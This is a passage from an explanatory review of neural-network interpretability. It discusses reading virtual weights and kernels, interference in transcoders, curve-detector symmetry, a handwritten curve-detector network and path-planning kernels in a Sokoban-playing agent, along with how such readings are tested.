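The researchers then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% raised the loss by 0.01 nats, their unit of prediction error, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Both increases are small, since the full model's loss was 3.38 nats and random guessing would give 8.32. Removing the same share of weights by size did far more damage.

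But 30% of 331 million is about 99 million weights. The researchers estimate that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take only 2.43% of the weights, but that is about 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. The estimate adds up the effects of removing one weight at a time and may be too optimistic. Filtering out interference makes individual weights easier to interpret, but the remaining description is still too long to read from beginning to end. Turner and colleagues suspect that the same model would need fewer weights if the features were better chosen.

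*Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* tries to get such features by training them to have few connections, on the grounds that a program function with ten inputs is easier to understand than one with ten thousand. Standard sparse autoencoders limit how many features are active at once, but not how many earlier features each one depends on.

### Weights adjusted for how often features occur together

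In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng used a cheaper correction on three vision transformers. For each pair of transcoder features, they multiplied the virtual weight by the share of cases in which both features are active:

$$\hat w_{s\to t}=\Pr(a_s>0\ \text{and}\ a_t>0)\;w_{s\to t}$$

In the pentagon example, this would shrink the weight from dogs to flowers almost to zero if the two rarely appear together.

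To test the adjusted weights, they chose the ten concepts that a class depends on most according to each ranking, replaced their activations with averages, and measured how often the model still classified images correctly. The table gives the mean accuracy over 50 ImageNet categories. (DINO learned from images without labels, and the third model from category labels.)

| Ten concepts chosen by | CLIP | DINO | Labelled images |
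|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Chance | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Raw virtual weight | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Frequency of joint activity alone | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Virtual weight adjusted for joint activity | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The adjusted weights found the most important concepts in all three models. Frequency alone did no better than raw weights, so the weights must contribute something beyond favouring common concepts, whose removal would hurt accuracy anyway. Removing random concepts raised CLIP's accuracy by six points, which suggests that differences of this size may be noise. The adjusted weights beat raw weights by far more than six points in CLIP, but by only five in DINO.

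The adjustment misses inhibitory weights that work perfectly, because such a weight keeps its target at zero whenever its source is active. The two features are then never active together, and the adjusted weight is zero. The negative weights from windows at the bottom of the car neuron's kernel could rank low for this reason. For weights into a feature, Turner and colleagues avoid the problem by computing what the feature's activation would have been without the weight, so their method also counts cases where the weight switched the feature off.

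### When the strongest weights are informative

In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about raw weights. Their method, WeightLens, describes a transcoder feature in a language model from the weights alone, without a text dataset or a second model to write explanations. They observed that many strong virtual weights match the connections found by tracing the model's computation on relevant text.

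WeightLens keeps a token as a candidate only if its weight to the feature is at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the average, depending on the model. It also takes candidates from earlier features with unusually strong connections to the feature. It then runs the model on each candidate token and discards those that do not activate the feature. This check is necessary because large collections of weights contain outliers by chance. Among 50,000 normally distributed random weights, about three would lie more than four standard deviations from the average.

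The method produced a validated description for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. By automated measures, these descriptions matched or beat those written from examples of strong activation, except that they left out more of the things the features responded to. Most of the remaining features depend on context, which weights from single tokens do not capture. Descriptions based on activations were also poor for those features.

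These results conflict less than they seem to. Turner and colleagues also found features whose largest weights are helpful, and WeightLens would probably have kept the Chinese-text feature's connections. WeightLens tests only the tokens that activate a feature, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues warn that the tokens a feature promotes in the output may be noisy. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is one of these output weights. An unusually strong weight is therefore a good candidate for a connection with a function, but it still needs to be tested on real activations.

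Some researchers decompose the weights instead of the activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of parts, *W* ≈ Σ *u_c v_c*<sup>T</sup>, where each part detects one input pattern *v_c* and produces one output pattern *u_c*. Singular value decomposition does this too, but their method can use more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The researchers train the parts so that only a few matter for any one input, and check this during training by removing the others in whatever combination does the most damage. In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, they found mostly interpretable parts and used them to edit how the model predicts emoticons. They say that parameter decomposition applies readily to any architecture. However, Olah and colleagues doubt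 that the weights are always a sum of separate mechanisms. If two features share one dimension with opposite signs and the network has to double both, a single weight of 2 doubles both. Turner and colleagues add that multiplying the parts of successive layers will produce similar interference.

### What carries over to convolutional networks

All these measurements of interference come from toy models and transformers. For convolutional networks, the studies by Gorton and Bozoukov support the claim that directions can be easier to interpret than neurons, but neither counts how many virtual weights are helpful or harmful. The cause of interference also applies to convolutional networks, because the formula for leaking weights requires only a linear step between overlapping features, and a convolution is such a step at every offset, followed by a ReLU.

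In a convolutional layer, each leak is a scaled copy of a whole kernel, because the overlaps between directions don't depend on the position in the window. If wheels excite cars along the bottom row, petals will excite dogs along the bottom row too, at 12% of the strength. An orderly kernel between two features is therefore good evidence that training produced some kernel with that layout, but not that the connection between those two features has a function. If many leaks of similar size add up, the sum may have no clear pattern.

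InceptionV1's bottlenecks could cause interference even between neurons with one meaning each. In mixed4c's 5×5 branch, the expanded kernels contain about 16 times as many weights as the branch itself, so training cannot set them independently. Some expanded weights may only be side effects of useful weights that share the same channels. The car neuron is in this branch, so a large kernel from an unrelated neuron in mixed4b would not necessarily mean the network uses that neuron to detect cars.

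The proportions found in the language model probably don't apply to InceptionV1. The language model's parts exchange information through a list of 256 numbers with no ReLU acting on them, so there is no particular reason for its features to line up with single entries. In InceptionV1, a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, and researchers could label most neurons in the first five layers. Features that line up with neurons overlap less, so a weight connecting two features affects other features less. Interference should therefore distort readings of the early layers less than readings of mixed4 and mixed5, where researchers could confidently label a smaller share of neurons. Vision transformers also process photographs, but they are closer to the language model in this respect.

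Listing every virtual weight would be impractical even for InceptionV1. With 16 features per neuron, mixed4b and mixed4c have 8,192 features each, so there are 67 million kernels between these two layers, in a network with 6.8 million parameters. Checking a particular kernel is much easier. A researcher can run the network on photographs and count how often the two features are active at the offsets where the kernel has large weights. The offsets matter because two features can often appear in the same photograph but never in the arrangement that matches the kernel's large weights. For the car neuron, the researcher would count windows above the centre and wheels below it.

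## Testing a reading by changing the weights

Changing a kernel's weights shows what the network would do without that kernel, while counting how often windows appear above wheels shows only whether the kernel has the chance to matter. Olah and colleagues call claims about circuits falsifiable because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights.

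In the 3×3 car neuron from earlier, the prediction is simple arithmetic. Two edits change its totals as follows:

| Edit | Upright car | Upside-down car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −8 |
| Wheel weights in the bottom row set to 0 | 0 | −8 |
| The two kernels swapped | −8 | 2 |

In a real network, the prediction can fail if a label is wrong, if weights that nobody looked at matter, or if later layers compensate for the edit. Researchers have tested readings by removing parts of a network, building a replacement from the description, and rescaling kernels.

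### Removing the right-facing head and neck

Because the dog-head circuit has a separate pathway for each direction, removing a neuron from one pathway should cause errors mainly for animals that face one way. Olah reported in the 2020 talk that without the right-facing head-with-neck detector, the network misclassifies animals facing right.

The published slides give this result in one sentence. They omit the error rates, the number of photographs, and what happened to animals facing left. The more detailed analysis promised in *Zoom In* never appeared in the Circuits thread.

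A convincing version would need a comparison, and mirroring the photographs would provide one. A mirrored copy shows the same animal against the same background, so only the direction differs. If the reading is right, the results should look like this:

| Removed | Animals facing right | The same photographs, mirrored |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Few errors | Few errors |
| Right-facing head-with-neck neuron | More errors | Little change |
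| Left-facing head-with-neck neuron | Little change | More errors |
| An equally active neuron outside the circuit | Little change | Little change |

If removing the right-facing neuron caused as many errors on the mirrored photographs as on the originals, the neuron would be useful for recognizing animals, but its label would be wrong.

Even with these controls, the experiment would test the neuron's label more than the reading of any single kernel, because dropping a neuron cuts all its outgoing kernels, including any that inhibit the opposite pathway. The claim that a head excites the head-with-neck neuron only on the correct side of the neck is about one kernel. To test it, somebody could mirror that kernel and leave the other weights unchanged. If the claim is right, the head-with-neck neuron should then respond best when the head is on the wrong side.

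More direct pathways also lead to the later detectors, so the reading could have been correct even if removing the neuron had caused no errors. Olah's result suggests that these pathways could not fully replace the missing neuron, at least for the animals that the network misclassified.

*Understanding RL Vision* tests a more specific prediction on a network that plays CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. The researchers edited the network's weights by hand to blind it to certain hazards without otherwise changing its behaviour, then checked which hazards made the edited versions fail. An agent blinded to one kind of hazard should fail at that kind and still avoid the others. Random damage would be unlikely to produce this pattern, so the test is good evidence that the researchers had found the right weights.

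### Curve detectors and their rotated copies

Removing part of a network can show that the network needs it, but a reading also describes how the part works. The most thorough readings are of the curve detectors in mixed3b, which respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Their main inputs are line detectors and the smaller curve detectors of mixed3a.

The curved line of positive weights from similarly oriented early detectors rotates with the neuron. Suppose that one neuron detects arches and another detects curves that bulge to the right. In a simplified version, their kernels from the early detectors of the same orientation would be:

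```
Arch to arch        Right bulge to right bulge
0  0  0  0  0       0  1  0  0  0
0  0  0  0  0       0  0  1  0  0
0  1  1  1  0       0  0  1  0  0
1  0  0  0  1       0  0  1  0  0
0  0  0  0  0       0  1  0  0  0
```

The right-hand kernel is the left-hand one turned clockwise by 90 degrees. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, call this property equivariance. If *T* stands for a rotation, *T*(*c*) for the rotated version of the early detector *c*, and *T*(*k*) for the rotated version of the later detector *k*, then

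$$W[T(dx,dy),\,T(c),\,T(k)]=W[dx,dy,c,k]$$

Rotating both detectors and the kernel positions leaves the weights the same. InceptionV1's architecture does not enforce this. A convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position, but it does not have to learn the same weights for every orientation.

The symmetry means fewer kernels need to be read. Four early and four later curve detectors, with each set spaced 90 degrees apart, are connected by 4×4 = 16 kernels. If the symmetry is exact, a kernel's pattern, apart from its rotation, depends only on the angle between its two detectors, so there are only four different patterns. The symmetry also provides a test, because after reading one kernel you can predict its rotated versions before looking at them.

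Olah and colleagues show the weights for four such detectors. Kernels between matching orientations are excitatory and the others are inhibitory. But they picked these four for their clean weights and even spacing, so the example illustrates the rule but doesn't show how closely all ten detectors in the family follow it. Even if the ten were spaced evenly, 36 degrees apart, a 5×5 grid turned by 36 degrees would not line up with itself, so the symmetry could only be approximate. The researchers also warn that one neuron may have slightly different connections or a small exception, and that treating it as an exact copy could leave gaps in the explanation.

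The same kind of symmetry occurs in other circuits, including the high-low frequency detector circuit. Detectors for a contrast between two colours feed into neurons that respond to one colour surrounded by another, and the kernels connecting them have the same rotating pattern with inputs and outputs exchanged. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less prominent and mirrored pairs more common. For example, one neuron detects a human to the left of an animal, and another detects a human to the right. Human detectors excite each of these neurons on the side where the human should be and inhibit it on the other.

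To check that they had understood the families correctly, Olah and colleagues trained a new network, loosely based on InceptionV1. They forced half its neurons to have 16 rotated copies and made the other half insensitive to rotation. In the layer corresponding to mixed3b, the rotated neurons included detectors for curves, boundaries, parted fur and sharp protruding curves, all with counterparts in InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues count this as a successful prediction, because the architecture guaranteed rotated copies, but training determined which features they detected. The result is limited because the untuned network classified images very badly and because the comparison covers which features form, not the kernels between them.

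A similar sequence of features forms in a vision transformer, a very different architecture. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traced a feature for the upper half of curves. Colour-contrast features in the first layer combine into a line detector, line detectors combine into a curve detector, and lines and curves together produce the more complex feature. This supports the general account of how networks build curves, but not the spatial reading of the kernels, because a transformer does not connect these features with kernels.

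### A network with handwritten weights

If the description of the curve detectors is good enough, someone should be able to use it to build working ones. Olah did this with a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons in an empty network, over five layers ending in curve detectors. Olah calls this a "clean room" reimplementation, after the software practice of rewriting a program without looking at its code. The weights had to come from the researchers' understanding of the circuit rather than be copied from the original network.

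The procedure, according to Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, was:

1. Visualize and label the neurons in the first five layers, and group them into families.
2. Trace the connections from the curve detectors back to the image.
3. Summarize the circuit as a diagram of families. Edge-like filters, called Gabor filters, develop into rough lines, which combine into lines and early curves, which combine into the final curves.
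4. Set the weights of the empty network to reproduce these families and their connections.
5. Show both networks the same drawn curves and compare their responses.

At each stage, a detector has positive weights along the shape it detects. Every family consists of rotated copies, so a program can write one kernel and rotate it. This makes the program much shorter than the list of around 50,000 weights it produces.

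*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compares the handwritten curve detectors with the original ones on drawings with a range of radii and orientations, and reports that the handwritten detectors approximate the originals across this range. The handwritten network was not trained on any images, so its responses to curves must come from the algorithm that its designer wrote into it. The description is therefore sufficient to produce curve detectors that behave similarly on these drawings.

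Rabiza draws a stronger conclusion, that the match shows the description to reflect how the original circuit is organized. The responses alone do not establish this. Two different mechanisms can agree on every test that somebody happens to try:

| *a* | *b* | ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) | Smaller of *a* and *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

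A researcher who used only zeros and ones would find a perfect match and miss the difference in the last row. Drawn curves that vary only in radius and orientation are a similarly restricted set, so they cannot reveal that the handwritten detectors are less robust to colour and texture than the originals.

An engineer could design a curve detector out of edges and lines without studying InceptionV1. If its responses matched InceptionV1's, that would show that the engineer's method works, but not that InceptionV1 uses it. Reading InceptionV1's kernels connects the handwritten network to the original, because the kernels have the layout that the handwritten algorithm requires. That layout and the algorithm's correct responses together make a much better case that InceptionV1 uses the algorithm than either does alone.

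The reading also leaves out part of the circuit. *Zoom In* mentions many smaller weights into the curve detectors, and the researchers do not understand the role of these weights. The paper also does not rule out that something else occasionally activates these neurons. The match suggests that the smaller weights are not essential for detecting drawn curves. They may produce the tolerance to colour and texture, or do something that nobody has tested.

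A harder test would be to replace InceptionV1's own curve detectors with the handwritten ones and measure how much its accuracy falls. This would test how the detectors perform on photographs and whether later neurons can use them.

### Path channels in a Sokoban network

The most extensive published test of kernels between labelled channels comes from a network that plays Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes across a grid onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied this network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. It has three recurrent convolutional layers, meaning that their outputs feed back into them, and it runs each layer three times per move. Each layer's hidden state, the activations it carries over to the next run, has 32 channels.

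The network learned from rewards on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes on a 10×10 board. Its training algorithm was model-free, meaning nobody gave the network a simulation of the game or trained it to predict what each move would do.

Every channel has one cell for each square of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and found that many, which they call path channels, store planned moves. In a box-right channel, for example, a high activation on a square means that a box on that square will be pushed to the right.

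| What the channels represent | Number |
|---|---|
| A box's path in one direction | 20 |
| The agent's path in one direction | 10 |
| Paths in two or more directions | 29 |
| The agent's next action | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Nothing that the researchers could identify | 21 |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. Their labels come from comparing activations with what happened later in the game, not from the kernels, so using the labels to interpret the kernels is not circular.

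The labels are approximate, and the boundary between labelled and unlabelled channels is not sharp. Taufeeque and colleagues predicted each channel's activations from the board's contents and the agent's later moves, then correlated the predictions with the real activations. The average correlation was 0.66 for box-movement channels, 0.51 for agent-movement channels and 0.40 for unlabelled channels. They describe these figures as lower bounds because their yes-or-no features cannot represent a plan that is still developing or one that the network later discards.

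Two experiments test the labels causally. In one, the researchers set the stored values of a group of channels to zero and recomputed them from the previous picture of the board alone. This removes information from earlier moves but keeps what the network can compute immediately.

| Channels cleared | Fall in the share of levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
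| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The comparison between the last two rows is fair because both groups have the same number of channels. It shows that the path channels hold most of the information the network needs to keep between moves. The test does not measure whether a channel matters in other ways. The other 37 channels include the next-action channels, which are essential for choosing a move but don't need to store information for long.

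In the other experiment, the researchers overwrote activations to represent a different move and checked whether the agent made it. This worked in 88.1% of cases for the box- and agent-movement channels together, but in only 53.2% for the agent-movement channels alone. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the agent-movement channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and that they did not exclude cases where it was. Overwriting the next-action channels worked about 99% of the time.

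### Kernels that extend and retract a path

With labels for the channels at both ends, the 3×3 kernels between them become readable. A push to the right moves a box one square to the right. If a box-right channel is active on one square, a longer path in the same direction must include the next square too. Simplified versions of the kernels from this channel to itself are:

```
Forwards from a box     Backwards from a target
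0  0  0                 0  0  0
1  0  0                 0  0  1
0  0  0                 0  0  0
```

The kernel on the left activates a square if the channel is already active on the square to its left, so the path grows to the right. The kernel on the right activates a square if the channel is active on the square to its right, so a path that ends at a target grows back towards the box. Each application extends the path by one square.

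Other kernels produce turns by connecting channels for different directions. If a box moves right and then down, the downward push starts where the last push to the right ended. The kernel from box-right to box-down therefore also has its positive weight on the left. Turning kernels have smaller weights than straight ones, so a path continues straight where possible.

Unlike the outputs of a ReLU, activations in this network's hidden state can be negative. A positive weight can therefore pass on a negative value and lower the activation of the next square. The same kernel can then extend a path or retract it. Suppose that each square keeps its own value and adds that of the square to its right, with results limited to between −1 and 1. The table follows squares 1 to 4 of a row in two situations, with square 4 held constant:

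| Step | Square 4 leads to a target | Square 4 is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, −1 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, −1 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, −1, −1 |

On the left, a path grows back from the target. On the right, an obstacle erases an existing path from its far end.

The values at the ends of a path come from other kernels. Some of these connect the picture of the board to the path channels and start a path beside a box, the agent or a target. To read them, the researchers multiplied three successive sets of weights into 9×9 kernels. These expanded weights are exact except at the edges of the board, because no non-linear step separates the three sets, whereas for InceptionV1 they are an approximation. Kernels from the picture and from the target channels also add negative values where a path should stop. Without these negative values,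 the extension kernels would continue the path past the target.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested retraction by making the negative values on blocked squares positive. In one level, the network then planned a path through a wall. Across 512 levels, they looked for plans that weakened sharply next to a negative square. Making that square positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for channels that store distant moves, but in only 48.9% for channels that store the next few moves. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in those channels, such as choosing between paths.

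That choice depends on kernels that make different directions inhibit each other on the same square. The researchers built a level in which a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down. At first both paths were active, but after a couple of moves the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When they set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both paths stayed active. Unlike removing the head-with-neck neuron, this edit targeted specific kernels and had the effect expected from their signs, but the evidence comes from only one level.

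The network usually takes the shortest path, but none of these kernels measures length, which suggests that short paths win only because they connect first. To test this, the researchers started a level with two unfinished paths already in the hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer path, which had the higher activation on arrival. When the longer path started three squares short and the shorter path two squares short, the network chose the shorter one. Someone who knew only how the network plays would have expected it to choose the shorter path both times.

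Four more networks, trained from different random starts, developed similar structures. An automatic labelling method found between 28 and 36 box- and agent-movement channels in each, and their averaged kernels also extended paths forwards and backwards. Most of them had inhibition between directions. Averaging kernels over many channels makes the common pattern clearer but hides exceptions. In the original network, most individual kernels are shifted or have an extra square or two. Some shifts are expected, because many channels are displaced from the board by a square or more, and a kernel between two channels with different displacements has to correct for the difference.

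### Making the kernels stronger

The network often fails on boards much larger than 10×10. The extension kernels suggest that this happens because a path loses some activation with every square, and training only made the kernels strong enough for short distances. If so, multiplying the kernels by a number slightly above 1 should let paths extend further.

Suppose that each square passes on 80% of its activation to the next. Starting from an activation of 1, this gives:

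| Kernel multiplied by | Share passed on | After 10 squares | After 30 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| 1.2 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| 1.4 | 1.12 | 3.1 | 30 |

In the real network, activations cannot exceed 1, so in the last row they would stay at 1 instead of growing. A path at full strength everywhere might be hard for an obstacle to erase.

Increasing a channel's weight to itself changes what the network does, unlike the rescaling described earlier, which multiplies a channel's incoming weights and divides its outgoing weights by the same number. A weight from a channel to itself is both incoming and outgoing, so those two changes would cancel, and its size does not depend on the channel's units.

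Taufeeque and colleagues found that the original network solved a 20×20 level but failed on its 30×30 and 40×40 versions. When they strengthened the kernels, the network solved the 40×40 version. They give the strengthening factor as 1.4 in the main text, but in the appendix they report that a factor of 1.2 solved the level. At 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop and could not backtrack, and activations elsewhere changed chaotically. The 1.2 figure is more credible because the appendix describes what happened at both factors. With a factor of 1.2, the network also solved zigzag levels up to 25×25, whereas the original failed above 15×15.

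The result supports the explanation that paths fade with distance, and the researchers saw activations last longer after the change. It is weaker evidence for the extension kernels, because the successful edit strengthened the kernels that update the hidden state in general. Strengthening only those of the path channels worked less well, so something outside the labelled kernels must also help keep a long path active. The network's final layers accept only 10×10 boards, so on larger ones the researchers replaced them with a simple formula that predicts the next action from the hidden state. The larger boards therefore test only the recurrent part of the network.

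### Necessary, sufficient and complete

Each kind of test answers a different question about a reading:

| Test | Does the network need this part? | Is the description enough to reproduce the behaviour? | Does the description leave anything out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a neuron or kernel | Yes, if the predicted errors appear | Not tested | Not tested |
| Rebuilding from the description | Not tested | Yes, for the inputs compared | Only for those inputs |
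| Rescaling kernels | Yes, if the change has the predicted direction | Partly, if the size of the effect is also right | Not tested |

Removing a connection may not show that it matters if another connection can take over. Suppose a later neuron is active whenever either of two earlier neurons is. Removing one of them has no effect on images that activate both, so a researcher might conclude that neither is important, even though removing both would turn the later neuron off. In the Sokoban network, the path channels do not seem to replace one another in this way. Clearing the 37 random path channels, 63% of the total, caused 72% of the damage, so the remaining ones did not make up for the loss.

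The opposite error is to treat any damage as support for a reading. Most networks get worse when somebody deletes an active neuron, whatever its label. Removal is informative when the reading predicts which errors will appear and which will not, as in the game with hazards, or when the damage can be compared with that from a removal of equal size, as with the 37 other channels.

Rebuilding is the best of these tests of whether people understand the mechanism, because somebody has to state the algorithm in full, and a working handwritten network shows that this description is sufficient. Pruning shows that a set of connections is sufficient, but the pruned circuits in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* can preserve a neuron's behaviour before anyone knows what their kernels do. The advantage of pruning is that it uses the trained weights, so it can't succeed through a different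 algorithm that the researcher invented.

None of the experiments proves that a reading is complete. Rabiza cites a strict standard from the philosophy of science, by which an explanation must include every part that makes a causal difference. He argues that explanations of neural networks can leave out details of the hardware. Unexplained weights are a more serious omission, because they are part of the computation. In the 2020 talk, Olah posed fully understanding a single network as a challenge and asked how anyone would formalize it.

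Researchers can estimate what a description misses by removing or replacing everything it omits. In the Sokoban network, clearing the memory of the channels outside the plan lowered the solve rate by 10.5%. Taufeeque and colleagues also largely ignored the cell state, a second store of information in each layer, although replacing it with its average at the start of each move lowered the solve rate by 21%. Both effects are much smaller than the effect of clearing the path channels, but neither is negligible.

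They also list behaviour that their account does not explain. The agent sometimes moves one box partway, switches to another and then returns to the first, and the kernels do not show what triggers the switch. Slightly changing the shape of an obstacle or moving the agent by one square can make the network choose a different plan for no apparent reason.
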